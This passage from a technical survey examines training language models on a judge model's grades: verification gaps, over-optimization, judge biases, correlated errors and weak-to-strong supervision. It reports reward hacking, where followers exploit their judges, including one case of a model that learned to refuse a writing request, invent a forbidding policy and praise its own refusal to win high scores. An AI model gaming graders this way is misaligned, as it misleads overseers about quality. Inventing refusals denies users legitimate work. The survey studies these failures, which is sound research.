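where *q* is the follower's probability for an answer, *q*₀ is the same probability before training, and *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The loss falls as the follower shifts probability from rejected answers to preferred ones, and the constant *β* controls how far it moves from its starting point.

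With rubric rewards, the judge grades an answer against a list of criteria. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI with about eleven physician-written criteria each. The judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that checking an answer against a known solution is equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no known solution. They can also complement mechanical checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which combining the two worked better than using either alone.

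### Recognizing an answer the judge could not write

Solving a large sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. If checking is also easier than solving for language models, a judge can reward answers it could not have written.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how far this is true. Let *J*(*f*) be the average score of a model *f*, and let *f*[*g*] stand for the answers of *f* that remain after a judge *g* has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

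gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*g*]) − *J*(*f*).

Each model wrote 128 answers to every question, and a judge graded each answer once. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the best-graded answers with that of all 128. The difference is zero if the judge's filter is no better than discarding answers at random. In most of the experiments, the model graded its own answers.

On school maths problems, medium-sized and large models that gave reasons before grading always had a positive gap, usually of about two to four percentage points. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for models of every size. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it. Even when a task is easy to check in theory, filtering helps only if the judge can actually do the checking. On four-by-four sudoku grids, filtering raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model from 9% to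 26%, but models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing.

When one model graded another, the gap grew with the capability of the judge and shrank with the capability of the model that wrote the answers. A stronger judge therefore filters answers better, but as the model writing them improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to spot. When each model judged its own answers and was repeatedly trained on the filtered results, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds.

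These models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's judges reason at much greater length, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date, but the underlying difficulty remains. In *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026), weaker models compared their own answers with those of stronger teachers. Their verdicts were right only 25% of the time, worse than chance, because they tended to prefer their own answers. Recognizing a better answer is often easier than writing one, but a judge can be too weak to do it.

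### How far imperfect grades can take a follower

Suppose a follower gets 30% of its answers right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 27 of the 30 right ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 27 of the 41 accepted answers, or 66%, are right. If the follower learns to reproduce the accepted answers, its accuracy will rise from 30% to 66%.

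The calculation is simpler in odds. Let *p* be the follower's chance of being right, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. After a round of training, the new chance *p*′ satisfies

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = (*a*/*b*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

Here *a*/*b* is 4.5, so each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.5, and the follower's accuracy rises from 30% to 66%, then 90%, then 97.5%. A much worse judge, which accepted 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, would multiply the odds by only 1.2, so the follower would need about 25 rounds instead of three to reach 97.5%.

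The formula does not include the judge's own accuracy at solving the problems. If the judge answers 70% of them correctly, the follower overtakes it in the second round.

The judge's systematic errors limit how much the model can improve. If, on a tenth of the problems, the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, the model's odds of answering those problems correctly fall by a factor of 4.5 with each round of training.

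| Round | Problems the judge grades well | Problems it grades backwards | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 9% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 2% | 81% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 0.5% | 88% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The follower can never exceed 90%, however long the training runs, but that is still 20 points above the judge's own 70%.

Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for the probability *w* that the follower gives a wrong answer:

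d*w*/d*t* = −*η* (*a* − *b*) *w*²(1 − *w*)² / *σ*,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is now the standard deviation of the grades. If the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers die out, and random grading errors only slow this down. If it accepts wrong answers more often, they take over. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs while randomly corrupting the results of the tests, and its accuracy switched from rising to falling where *a* and *b* were equal, as the equation predicts.

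Another programming experiment, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), tested how much random grading error training can tolerate. The follower's best average test score was 0.89 when 5% of the grades were wrong and 0.85 when 40% were wrong. It was 0.78 at 50%, where the grades contain no information. Most of these scores come from one training run each.

The odds calculation makes several assumptions that may not hold in real training. One is that the follower has some chance of solving each problem, since multiplying odds of zero by 4.5 still gives zero. If the follower averaged 30% because it always solved 30% of the problems and never solved the rest, grading would not improve it.

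The grader's errors must also be independent, so that a wrong answer it accepts once will probably be rejected the next time. But graders often accept the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with incomplete sets of software tests, which accept certain faulty programs every time. The share of accepted programs that were faulty did not grow in any of three model families, but in two of them it did not shrink either.

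The judge's acceptance rates also have to stay the same as the follower changes. Song and colleagues' results suggest that grading gets harder as the follower improves. The follower may also learn to write answers that get high grades without being good, which the next section discusses. The calculation covers only the problems the follower trains on, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to new ones.

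### Followers compared with their judges

The cleanest test is *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs for olympiad problems. The model was first trained to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a specialist model with 685 billion parameters. It was then trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, graded its proofs from 0 to 7, using a rubric that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem.

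| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower at the start | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| Follower after copying | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| Follower after grading | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| Judge (GPT-OSS-20B) | 38.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 |
| Source of the copied proofs (DeepSeek-Math-V2) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
| Author of the rubrics (Gemini 3 Pro) | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

The follower finished ahead of its judge on all three tests. On IMO-ProofBench the lead is too small to mean much, and the follower already had it after copying. On the other two tests the follower was behind after copying and about six points ahead after training on grades. Gemini 3 Pro marked the two proof tests, so training on Gemini's rubrics might have given the follower an advantage there. That concern doesn't apply to IMO-AnswerBench, which only compares final answers with known solutions.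 One of the researchers checked a sample of the proofs by hand and found no clear sign that the follower was exploiting the grader.

The trained model remained far behind the two models that had supplied the proofs and rubrics. It came close to them only with a procedure that combines many attempts at each problem and uses about 22 times as much text. With this procedure, it scored 62.6% on ProofBench, slightly above DeepSeek-Math-V2's single-attempt score.

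Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, report a larger win. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 47.4% on a set of school maths questions. A 7-billion-parameter follower rose from 43.4% to 62.7% after training on the judge's grades. But the judge had an expert's reference answer to every question and only had to decide whether the follower's answer matched it. Training on grades from a simple program that looked for the reference answer in the follower's text raised the follower to 57.2%, so most of the improvement did not require a model as judge.

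In other experiments, the judge was not stronger than the follower. Ye and colleagues used a frozen copy of the follower, Qwen3-32B, as the judge, and the follower's score on the hardest HealthBench questions rose from 14.7% to 44.6%. When the follower graded its own answers throughout training, it reached 50.0%, compared with 46.2% for GPT-5. The knowledge of what a good answer should contain came from physicians' criteria. The follower beat GPT-5 only in a narrow sense, because its training questions came from an easier part of the same benchmark and its answers became less clear and readable as they grew longer.

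*DR Tulu* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter follower that searches the web and writes research reports. In one version, the judge was Qwen3-8B, the model the follower had started from. Training on its grades raised the follower's average score from 53.9 to 58.3, while Qwen3-8B itself scored 31.9 with the same search tools. But the follower was already well ahead of its judge before the grading began, because it had learned from worked examples. The judge also had search results to draw on when it wrote its rubrics.

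The judge can also be a vote over the follower's own answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had the follower answer each maths question 64 times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the most common one. The vote is usually more accurate than a single answer, so the follower starts out below its judge. On one set of competition questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter follower ended up more than 20 points more accurate than its original vote. As the follower improved, so did the votes that graded it. The follower trained on the test questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers, but in a separate check a larger model's gains carried over to other tests.

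Zuo and colleagues also explain why the method can work on hard questions. At the start of training on one difficult test, the vote chose the right answer only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong answer that won the vote and so correctly received no reward. But rewarding no answers at all would have been correct 87% of the time, because the follower was right only 13% of the time. When the vote is wrong, every right answer goes unrewarded, and *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the rewards are reliable only while the right answer holds the majority.

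Liu and colleagues trained a follower with 8 billion parameters that ranked above Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini on a creative writing test, but it had not really overtaken them. It had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it, and praise its own refusal, and the model grading the test gave these responses high scores.

Of these experiments, only those by Qu and colleagues and Su and colleagues show a follower that started below a stronger model and overtook it after training on its grades. In both, the stronger model graded with the help of material that a better source had written. None of the experiments shows a follower overtaking a frontier model that used only its own knowledge to grade.

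### How much a stronger judge adds

Replacing a judge with a much stronger one usually makes only a small difference to the follower's score, which suggests that the judge's own ability doesn't set the ceiling. The follower in *DR Tulu* scored 59.6 with judges from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, only 1.3 points more than with Qwen3-8B. In Su and colleagues' experiment, the follower scored 58.8% in maths with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 62.7% with a judge ten times that size. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a follower with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well when it judged itself as when models with 7 to 30 billion parameters judged it.

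Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, looked directly for the judge's knowledge in followers trained on its grades, across 814 training runs. The followers, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one nothing, and "I don't know" half a point. One of the judges was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger model. Yue and Vance compared the trained followers with an alternative that needs no training, in which the original model answers each new question 32 times and abstains on the questions where its answers disagree most.

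The followers that Claude graded scored only 0.3 points out of 100 higher than this, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Yue and Vance estimate that a knowledgeable judge corrected about one answer in a hundred on new questions. They say this is because a reward can only select among answers the follower already gives, and the judge is absent when the follower meets a new question. The trivia results of Song and colleagues suggest that factual recall is hard to improve through grading, and maths or programming might benefit more.

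A judge's systematic errors carried over to new questions much more easily. In the training set, one strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states. After training, the follower answered "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions about former capitals that it could answer before.

A judge still seems to need some minimum competence. Qu and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models they tried as judges could not apply the rubrics reliably, whereas GPT-OSS-20B did almost as well as the 120-billion-parameter version. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, even a 14-billion-parameter judge was easy to exploit if it graded without reasoning first. Beyond that minimum, good reference answers and rubrics appear to matter more than the judge's strength. If this also holds for much larger followers, a developer that lost access to a frontier grader could replace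 it fairly easily, provided it had the grading criteria.

### Grading compared with copying

Early comparisons favoured copying a stronger model's answers over training on its grades. Developers used to train a follower to copy answers from GPT-3.5, then train it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) showed that just copying GPT-4's answers worked better. Much of the apparent benefit of grading had come from using a stronger model to grade than to write the answers.

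Newer experiments rarely give the two methods equal computing time, but *DR Tulu* reports how much each used. Learning from worked examples took 136 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one specialised chip) and raised the average score by 22 points. The full run of reinforcement learning took 27,000 GPU-hours, about 200 times as many, and added about 12 more points. These figures leave out the resources used to produce the examples, but the difference is so large that learning from examples was clearly the more efficient way to make the first gains.

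The difference is expected because a grade from 0 to 7 carries at most three bits of information, far less than a copied proof. The judge also has to read everything the follower writes. In Ye and colleagues' first experiments, grading took 70–80% of the time for each training step.

However, copying stops helping sooner. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, copying accounted for nearly all of the improvement on IMO-ProofBench but less than two of the twelve points gained on IMO-AnswerBench. It also made the follower ramble, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of tokens, which reinforcement learning partly corrected. Ye and colleagues found that copying HealthBench's ideal answers reduced their follower's score from 20% to almost zero. Those answers included no reasoning, so the result is little evidence about copying a teacher whose answers do.

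The two methods therefore work best in sequence. In *DR Tulu*, a follower trained with reinforcement learning alone improved a great deal, but it finished below one that had first copied just 5% of the examples. But combining the methods does not guarantee that the follower will overtake its teacher. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter follower learned from both an 8-billion-parameter teacher's token-by-token scores and checks of its own final answers. The most accurate version still ended 5.4 points below the teacher.

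Grading also takes many more requests than copying answers, which is a drawback for a developer that relies on a rival's model. Qu and colleagues needed 1,024 grades for every update of the follower, so after eight updates they had requested more grades than the number of proofs they had copied. A developer can reduce the number of requests by training its own judge, as Su and colleagues did when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 verdicts from their larger judge. A later section covers DeepSeek's reported use of Claude as a grader.

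## What happens when the follower is as good as its judge

In the previous section's odds calculation, a follower could overtake its judge as long as the judge stayed as reliable as it was at the start. In real training, the judge becomes less reliable as the follower changes. A fixed judge eventually stops helping, and this can happen before or after the follower matches the judge's ability.

### Too much training on one judge

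Over-optimization is training that keeps raising the judge's score after true quality has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human grades would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as an answer's true quality. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences. They then optimized a follower against a small judge and tracked how the large model scored the follower's answers.

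They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the follower writes *n* answers and the judge's favourite is kept. The distance from the original follower is

*d* = √KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*q*(*y*)/*q*₀(*y*)) over the new answers *y*. Here *q*₀ and *q* are the probabilities of an answer before and after optimization. The gain in true quality, *R*, followed

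*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* *d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constant *α* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *β* sets how fast the judge's errors cancel the gain. Both depend on the judge and the method. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, best-of-*n* sampling gains most at *d* = 5, where *R* is 2.5, and the gain is gone by *d* = 10. A better judge, with a *β* of 0.05, would move the peak to *d* = 10 and double *R* there to 5. In reinforcement learning the peak comes at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). Any positive *β* gives a peak, so training or sampling against a fixed judge can raise quality only up to a limit, which is higher when the judge is better.

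Gao and colleagues also trained two followers with the same judge. The one with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. A stronger follower therefore has less to gain from a given judge, even if it doesn't exploit the judge any sooner. Penalizing the follower for moving away from its starting point did not raise the peak and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

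Random errors in the judge only slow a follower down, as the previous section explained, so they cannot explain the fall. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. When the score rises by one point, expected quality rises by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

which is half a point if the variances are equal. A constant error does no harm either, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Quality falls when the judge overrates particular kinds of answer and training makes those kinds more common. Since this depends on which errors a judge makes, some imperfect judges produce steady improvement and others an immediate decline.

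Newer training methods show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in training on rubrics. Its follower, Qwen3-8B, learned from GPT-4o mini's grades on medical questions. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, also graded the follower's answers to a separate set of questions. The scores from both judges rose until about step 240. Claude's score then fell from a peak of 31% to an average of 28% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%. Claude's grades are imperfect too, but a constant bias in either judge could not make the two scores move in opposite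 directions.

Liu and colleagues trained followers with judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that graded without reasoning first. Followers with larger judges peaked higher and declined later, but by the end all of them were exploiting their judges, and most were getting the top grade. Testing the judges on ordinary answers gave little warning of this. After fine-tuning, they agreed with the reference model almost as often as judges that did reason first. Rubrics written by the reference model raised their agreement further but did not prevent the exploitation.

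Sometimes a follower's grades rise while its true quality hardly changes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), one judge accepted 57% of answers to new problems at the start of training and 91% by the end. But when the followers always gave their most likely answer, their accuracy did not detectably improve under any judge. Their sampled answers did improve, by 13 and 23 points in two cases, because training concentrated probability on answers that were already the most likely. Lowering the sampling temperature would have had much the same effect without any training. Under two weaker judges, the smallest follower's accuracy fell to 9% and 2%.

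### What judges overrate

Style and length are the best-documented examples of what judges overrate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models as judges and measured style biases from 0.10 to 0.76, where zero means no bias. Answer order, a better-known problem, had an effect of at most 0.04. Three of the judges preferred longer answers, by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A follower would therefore learn to write longer or shorter answers depending on its judge. In the work on direct preference optimization, correcting for length did not remove over-optimization and may have made it worse.

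Many judges also overrate their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Because this compares ranks of the same answers, writing well doesn't by itself make a model look biased. The bias remained when the judges had no rubric, and revealing who had written each answer reduced it only slightly. In simulated conversations with patients, it was about half as large.

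In other tests, judges favour their own answers less consistently. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) used a different measure on 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three did neither. A judge's self-preference matters for a follower mainly if the follower has first copied the judge's answers, because it then writes like the judge and may get better grades for the resemblance.

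Training can expose biases in a judge that nobody knew about. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer that rewrote prompts to raise a judge's score converged on the keywords the judge responded to, because copying them was easier than finding real software defects. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times, with stricter definitions and limits on the score, but the problem remained.

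### Mistakes the judge and follower share

A judge that isn't biased toward length or style will still accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

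The overlap remains large among recent frontier models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that turns such a correlation into a rate of joint error. If two models are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

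*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two models that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent, and in 4.8% of cases if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

Now suppose that one of these models is the follower, the other is its judge, and every question has two possible answers. If the judge grades each answer only by whether it matches its own, training corrects the follower in the 3.2% of cases where only the follower was wrong, but makes it wrong in the 3.2% where only the judge was wrong. The 4.8% of cases where both were wrong don't change. The follower's error rate therefore stays at 8%, the same as the judge's. The follower can improve on that only if the judge recognizes right answers that it would not have given itself, as it can when checking an answer is easier than finding one.

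A panel of judges seems an obvious remedy, but correlated errors limit what it can add. Hossain and colleagues calculate that *n* judges carry as much independent information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The three frontier judges count as 1.4, and no number of judges with that correlation would count as more than 1.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar figure of 2.2 for a panel of nine, all of which were wrong together on 5.1% of the questions.

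Choosing a judge from another company helps little. Among the 15 open-weight models that Gorbett and colleagues tested, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when the models' beliefs were read another way. Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent, since the frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' study shared few errors with small open-weight models. But the mixed panel's majority verdict was less accurate than that of the three frontier judges alone.

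### Why a judge near parity saves little human grading

Once a follower is as good as its judge, the judge's scores are a poor guide to whether further training is helping. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones. In an extreme case, this reverses the ranking. A judge might answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while two followers get all of those right and score 80% and 90% overall. Graded against the judge's answers, the first follower would score 90% and the second 80%.

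The usual remedy is to have people grade a small sample, measure how far the judge is off, and correct its average score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much human work this can save. Let *ρ* now be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. However many answers the judge grades, the best unbiased estimate is worth at most

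1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

times as many human grades as the developer collected. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the follower's answers are, *ρ*² cannot exceed one half and the factor cannot exceed two. The subtitle of the paper sums this up as "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data".

A judge that is no more accurate than the follower can give only limited help. If both are right 90% of the time, the judge's mistakes are as common as the follower's, so when the judge rejects an answer, either one could easily be wrong. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within one percentage point takes about 6,100 human grades without a judge, and at least 3,100 with unlimited help from such a judge.

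The theorem assumes that the judge is no better at judging than the follower is at answering. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes, a more general version allows a saving of up to a factor of four, and the saving can be larger still where checking is much easier than solving. In tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, the factor stayed below two, often far below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

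The theorem is about evaluation and does not limit how good a follower can become. A constant bias in the grades, for example, distorts an estimate of average accuracy but does not harm training. Qu and colleagues' proof-writing model, described in the previous section, overtook its judge without contradicting the theorem. The theorem still matters for training because the developer has to know when to stop. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, only the second, stronger judge's grades showed that quality had peaked at step 240. A developer at the frontier has no stronger judge to use, so it has to pay for human grades. Its existing judge can at best halve the number it needs.

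### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A follower at parity with its judge may still know things that the judge does not. Weak-to-strong generalization relies on this knowledge, which the stronger model acquired in pre-training and a weaker model's labels can bring out. The standard experiment comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. The share of the gap recovered is

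(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct answers − small model),

where each term is an accuracy. If the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 75% with weak labels and 90% with correct answers, it has recovered half.

GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on ordinary language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a term to the loss that let GPT-4 keep confident answers that contradicted the labels raised this to nearly 80%. When trained as a reward model, GPT-4 recovered only about a tenth of the gap, which is discouraging for a developer hoping to train its next judge on an older one's judgments.

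Later theory explains some of the limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Training for too long reduces the disagreement, because the strong model learns to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Similar models also disagree less, and Gorbett and colleagues cite evidence that similarity makes weak supervision less effective. A follower that has spent months copying its judge is therefore unlikely to gain much from that judge's supervision.

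The same thing can happen when the follower trains on grades instead of labels. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the follower was the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. The follower started slightly below its judge's accuracy on the task and soon passed it. The judge's verdicts risked becoming less reliable as training went on, but having two copies of the follower debate in front of the judge reduced this problem.

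Weak supervision can make a follower better than its supervisor, but the follower's own pre-training limits how much better. The method suits a developer whose base model is stronger than its judge. If a developer trails the frontier because its base model is weaker, that model has little hidden knowledge to bring out.

### The follower as its own judge

A follower that grades itself at least has a judge that improves along with it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model wrote several answers to each instruction, graded them, and trained on its own preferences by direct preference optimization. The improved model then repeated the process. Both its answers and its grading got better with each round, though the researchers expected the gains to level off in practice.

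*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version of self-rewarding training in which the reward for an answer is log *q*(*y*), the log of the probability that the model already gives it. Training on this reward makes likely answers even more likely, as lowering the temperature does, so it can't correct systematic errors. Asking the model to think about an answer before judging it provides more information than the probability alone, but in Song and colleagues' experiments that benefit soon ran out.

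Progress levels off partly because the model gets better at answering faster than at judging. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, a method that has the model grade its own grading as well as its answers and trains it on both. This can keep the judge improving for longer, but it adds no outside information. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that errors can build up in such loops until the judge marks every answer correct. Self-grading can therefore improve the model only as far as making its existing knowledge consistent allows.

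### Better judges and human grades

Replacing the judge with a newer model raises the limit on how good the follower can get. As discussed in the previous section, a stronger judge often adds little to a follower's score, and its main benefit may be that the follower can train for longer before it starts to exploit the grades. But the new judge also makes errors, and the follower eventually starts to exploit those too. A follower that depends on rivals for better judges also has to wait for each release. The replacement doesn't have to be the newest frontier model, however. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that small judges fine-tuned for the job often outperform frontier models that have only been given instructions.

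Changing what the judge looks at is an option that takes fewer resources. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut always earned a reward. On science questions, this reduced the follower's decline from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. Its peak score rose by only about two points, and barely changed on medical questions, so the method mostly protects gains that the judge had already made possible.

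Human grades bring in information that neither model has, and a small number is enough to correct a judge's average score. If human grades on a sample show that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the judge accepts 76% of the follower's answers, then the follower's true accuracy is (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this correction reduces the bias once the human sample is large enough, and that an unreliable judge requires a much larger sample. The judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers can differ between the models it grades, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) stresses, so a developer has to measure them again as the follower changes.

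Correcting an average does not tell the follower which of its answers were wrong. For that, the developer has to retrain the judge on human verdicts about the follower's latest answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that doing this repeatedly slows over-optimization but helps less each time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one explanation. In their model, a judge trained on *M* comparisons can improve a follower by at most

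*σ* √(2 min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *σ* is the spread in quality among possible answers, *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers that suit a given question. They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the human graders and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely. Once *M* is the limiting factor, progress is very slow. Leaving *p* aside, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million would raise the maximum gain by only about 40%.

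In principle, enough human grading removes the limit set by the judge's mistakes. The follower is then limited by how well the graders can tell good answers from bad ones and by the cost of their time. Where tests and proof checkers exist, they do the same job far more cheaply.

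## What game-playing systems show

The rules of a board game decide who won, so checking the result takes almost no effort and is always accurate. Programs have been learning these games from stronger players since long before language models existed. One chess network copied a stronger program and remained weaker than it, while a Go program overtook the people whose games it had learned from. Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, trained on the evaluations of its closest rival.

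### A copy without its teacher's search

Strong chess and Go programs usually combine an evaluation, which estimates each side's chances in a position, with a search. The search tries sequences of moves and replies, evaluates the positions they lead to, and picks the move that scores best against the opponent's strongest replies. The chess program Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, according to the Stockfish team's notes on version 18.

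In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network plays chess if it copies the judgments of Stockfish 16, a program that searches ahead, but does no searching of its own. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds of search for each move. Producing all 15.3 billion estimates one after another would have taken about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters, of the same type as a language model, to predict these estimates. In a game, the network plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

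The network learned to reproduce each of these scores, and its training did not use the results of the games, so it was copying even though the scores look like a judge's grades.

Ruoss and colleagues then held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. The copy's Elo rating was 2299 and its teacher's was 2711, which implies that the copy would score about 8.5% of the points in a match between them. The tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which had learned chess from games against themselves (self-play). Both played with and without search, which gives an idea of how much search adds to their strength.

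| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network scores every legal move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Copy of Stockfish | – | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish itself) |

Search adds 440 points to Leela's best search-free result and 478 to AlphaZero's. The copy's shortfall of 412 points is about the same size, so its lack of search could account for most of it. The comparison is rough because the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they use. But Leela's network also beat the copy when neither used search, even though Leela had no stronger program to learn from.

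A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each position, while a search can follow a forced sequence of moves to its end. On 10,000 chess puzzles, most of which depend on such sequences, the copy solved 95.4% and its teacher 99.8%, so the copy failed 23 times as many. Enlarging the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but then doubling its size added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues are unsure whether further growth would close the gap.

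Some of the copy's weaknesses came from information missing from the scores it was trained on. Stockfish distinguishes a forced checkmate in three moves from one in five, but the researchers recorded both as a 100% chance of winning. The copy therefore couldn't learn from the scores to prefer the quicker mate, and in winning positions it sometimes switched between plans until it lost the win. The researchers fixed this by having Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

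More detailed scores helped. In tests with smaller networks, a network trained on the scores of all legal moves solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one trained only on Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7%. Most of that difference probably comes from the amount of data, since scoring every move gives about 29 times as many examples.

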